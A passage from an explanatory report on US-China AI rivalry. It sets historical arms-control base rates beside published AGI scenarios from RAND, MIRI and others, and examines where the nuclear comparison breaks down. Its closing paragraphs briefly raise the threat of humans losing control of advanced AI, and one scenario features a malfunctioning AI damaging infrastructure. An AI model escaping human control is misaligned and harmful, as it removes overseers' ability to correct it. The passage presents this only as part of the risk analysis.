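| A great power secretly and seriously breaks an agreement | 3 or 4 of 7 agreements | Leaves out undiscovered cheating |
| Open peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed rival's programme | None in five rivalries | Too few cases to rule it out |
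| Deployment before a weapon is ready, for fear of a rival | No good count | Governments rarely admit it, and armies have other reasons to hurry |

These shares do not add up to 100%, because one rivalry can follow several courses. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the same year that they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union then broke.

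### Published scenarios

Several groups have instead described how competition over AI might unfold. The most detailed set of scenarios is in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). Its eight scenarios differ in whether one actor or many develop AGI, and in the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or development stops before AGI arrives.

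| Scenarios | Date and method | Closest to the three courses |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, eight | July 2025, a literature review and 26 interviews | A treaty that both powers evade, and a war that halts AGI |
| Barnett and Scher, four | May 2025, their own analysis | An agreed halt, an American race for control, and a standoff based on threats of sabotage |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation, five | Published in 2026, from a March 2025 workshop of about 30 people | Rival superintelligences that could fight an extremely fast war |
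| Centre for Future Generations, five | July 2025, expert consultation and systematic combinations of uncertainties | Includes futures in which progress levels off |

Pavel and colleagues' "Corked Bottle" scenario is the clearest example of agreed restraint turning into secret programmes. A malfunctioning AI damages critical infrastructure, and frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both join, then continue developing AGI more slowly in secret. Each watches the other for scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth that might reveal a violation.

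Each step added to a story like this makes it less likely, even though the extra detail makes it seem more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an accident within ten years, a 40% chance that it would lead to a treaty, and a 50% chance that both powers would then cheat. The chance of the whole sequence is 10%.

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and do not present them as predictions. They cite Thomas Schelling's warning against "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". They also acknowledge that they interviewed mostly AI experts, who may give the technology too much weight. One of the eight scenarios is a war, but this does not mean that war has a one in eight chance.

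Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, come closer to a forecast by rating how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened, though not how likely it is. They consider the risk of war high in both the American race for control and the sabotage standoff, medium if governments leave AI companies largely alone, and low under an agreed halt, the option MIRI campaigns for. They are very unsure whether a sabotage standoff is likely or would be stable.

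*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) draws on a Canadian workshop of intelligence officials, researchers and people from industry. Its five scenarios for 2030 depend on how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, also sets out plausible futures to help governments plan. None of RAND, MIRI or the workshop gives a probability for a treaty or an attack.

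Forecasts of the technology are easier to find, but they are little help in predicting what governments will do with it. In the 2023 survey that asked more than 2,700 AI researchers about extinction, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that such estimates have since shifted to much earlier dates. If AGI arrives sooner, governments will have less time to build the trust and inspection systems that past agreements needed.

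### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments built, the most capable AI comes from private companies. A company may release a system early to beat a domestic competitor, so early deployment is likely even if the United States and China trust each other. A president also cannot promise that companies will hold back if no law requires them to. However, Pavel and colleagues point out that companies may struggle to pay for AGI development if it brings no commercial benefit. A race could then fade for lack of money, as the naval race did before 1914.

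AI is also software, which people can copy, so secret programmes are more likely and attacks are less useful. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it was the stronger, which is a common way for wars to begin.

States are more likely to act first when the balance of power changes quickly. The Soviet Union needed about two decades to match American nuclear forces, and during that time each government learned how the other behaved in a crisis. An AI breakthrough could shift the balance before rivals had time to negotiate.

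Unlike a warhead, an AI model has civilian uses, and the same model can help a doctor, a bank and a missile designer. This makes secret programmes more likely and a complete ban less likely, but it matters less for rules on particular uses, such as nuclear launch decisions.

Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but no comparable event has settled what superintelligence could do. A serious AI accident might bring governments' views of the danger closer together, and would make at least limited restraint more likely.

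According to Rendall and colleagues, an AI arms race carries two familiar dangers, losing to a rival and starting a war, and a new one, losing control of the weapon itself. A nuclear missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it. Restraint would be more likely if the American and Chinese governments both took the danger of losing control seriously.
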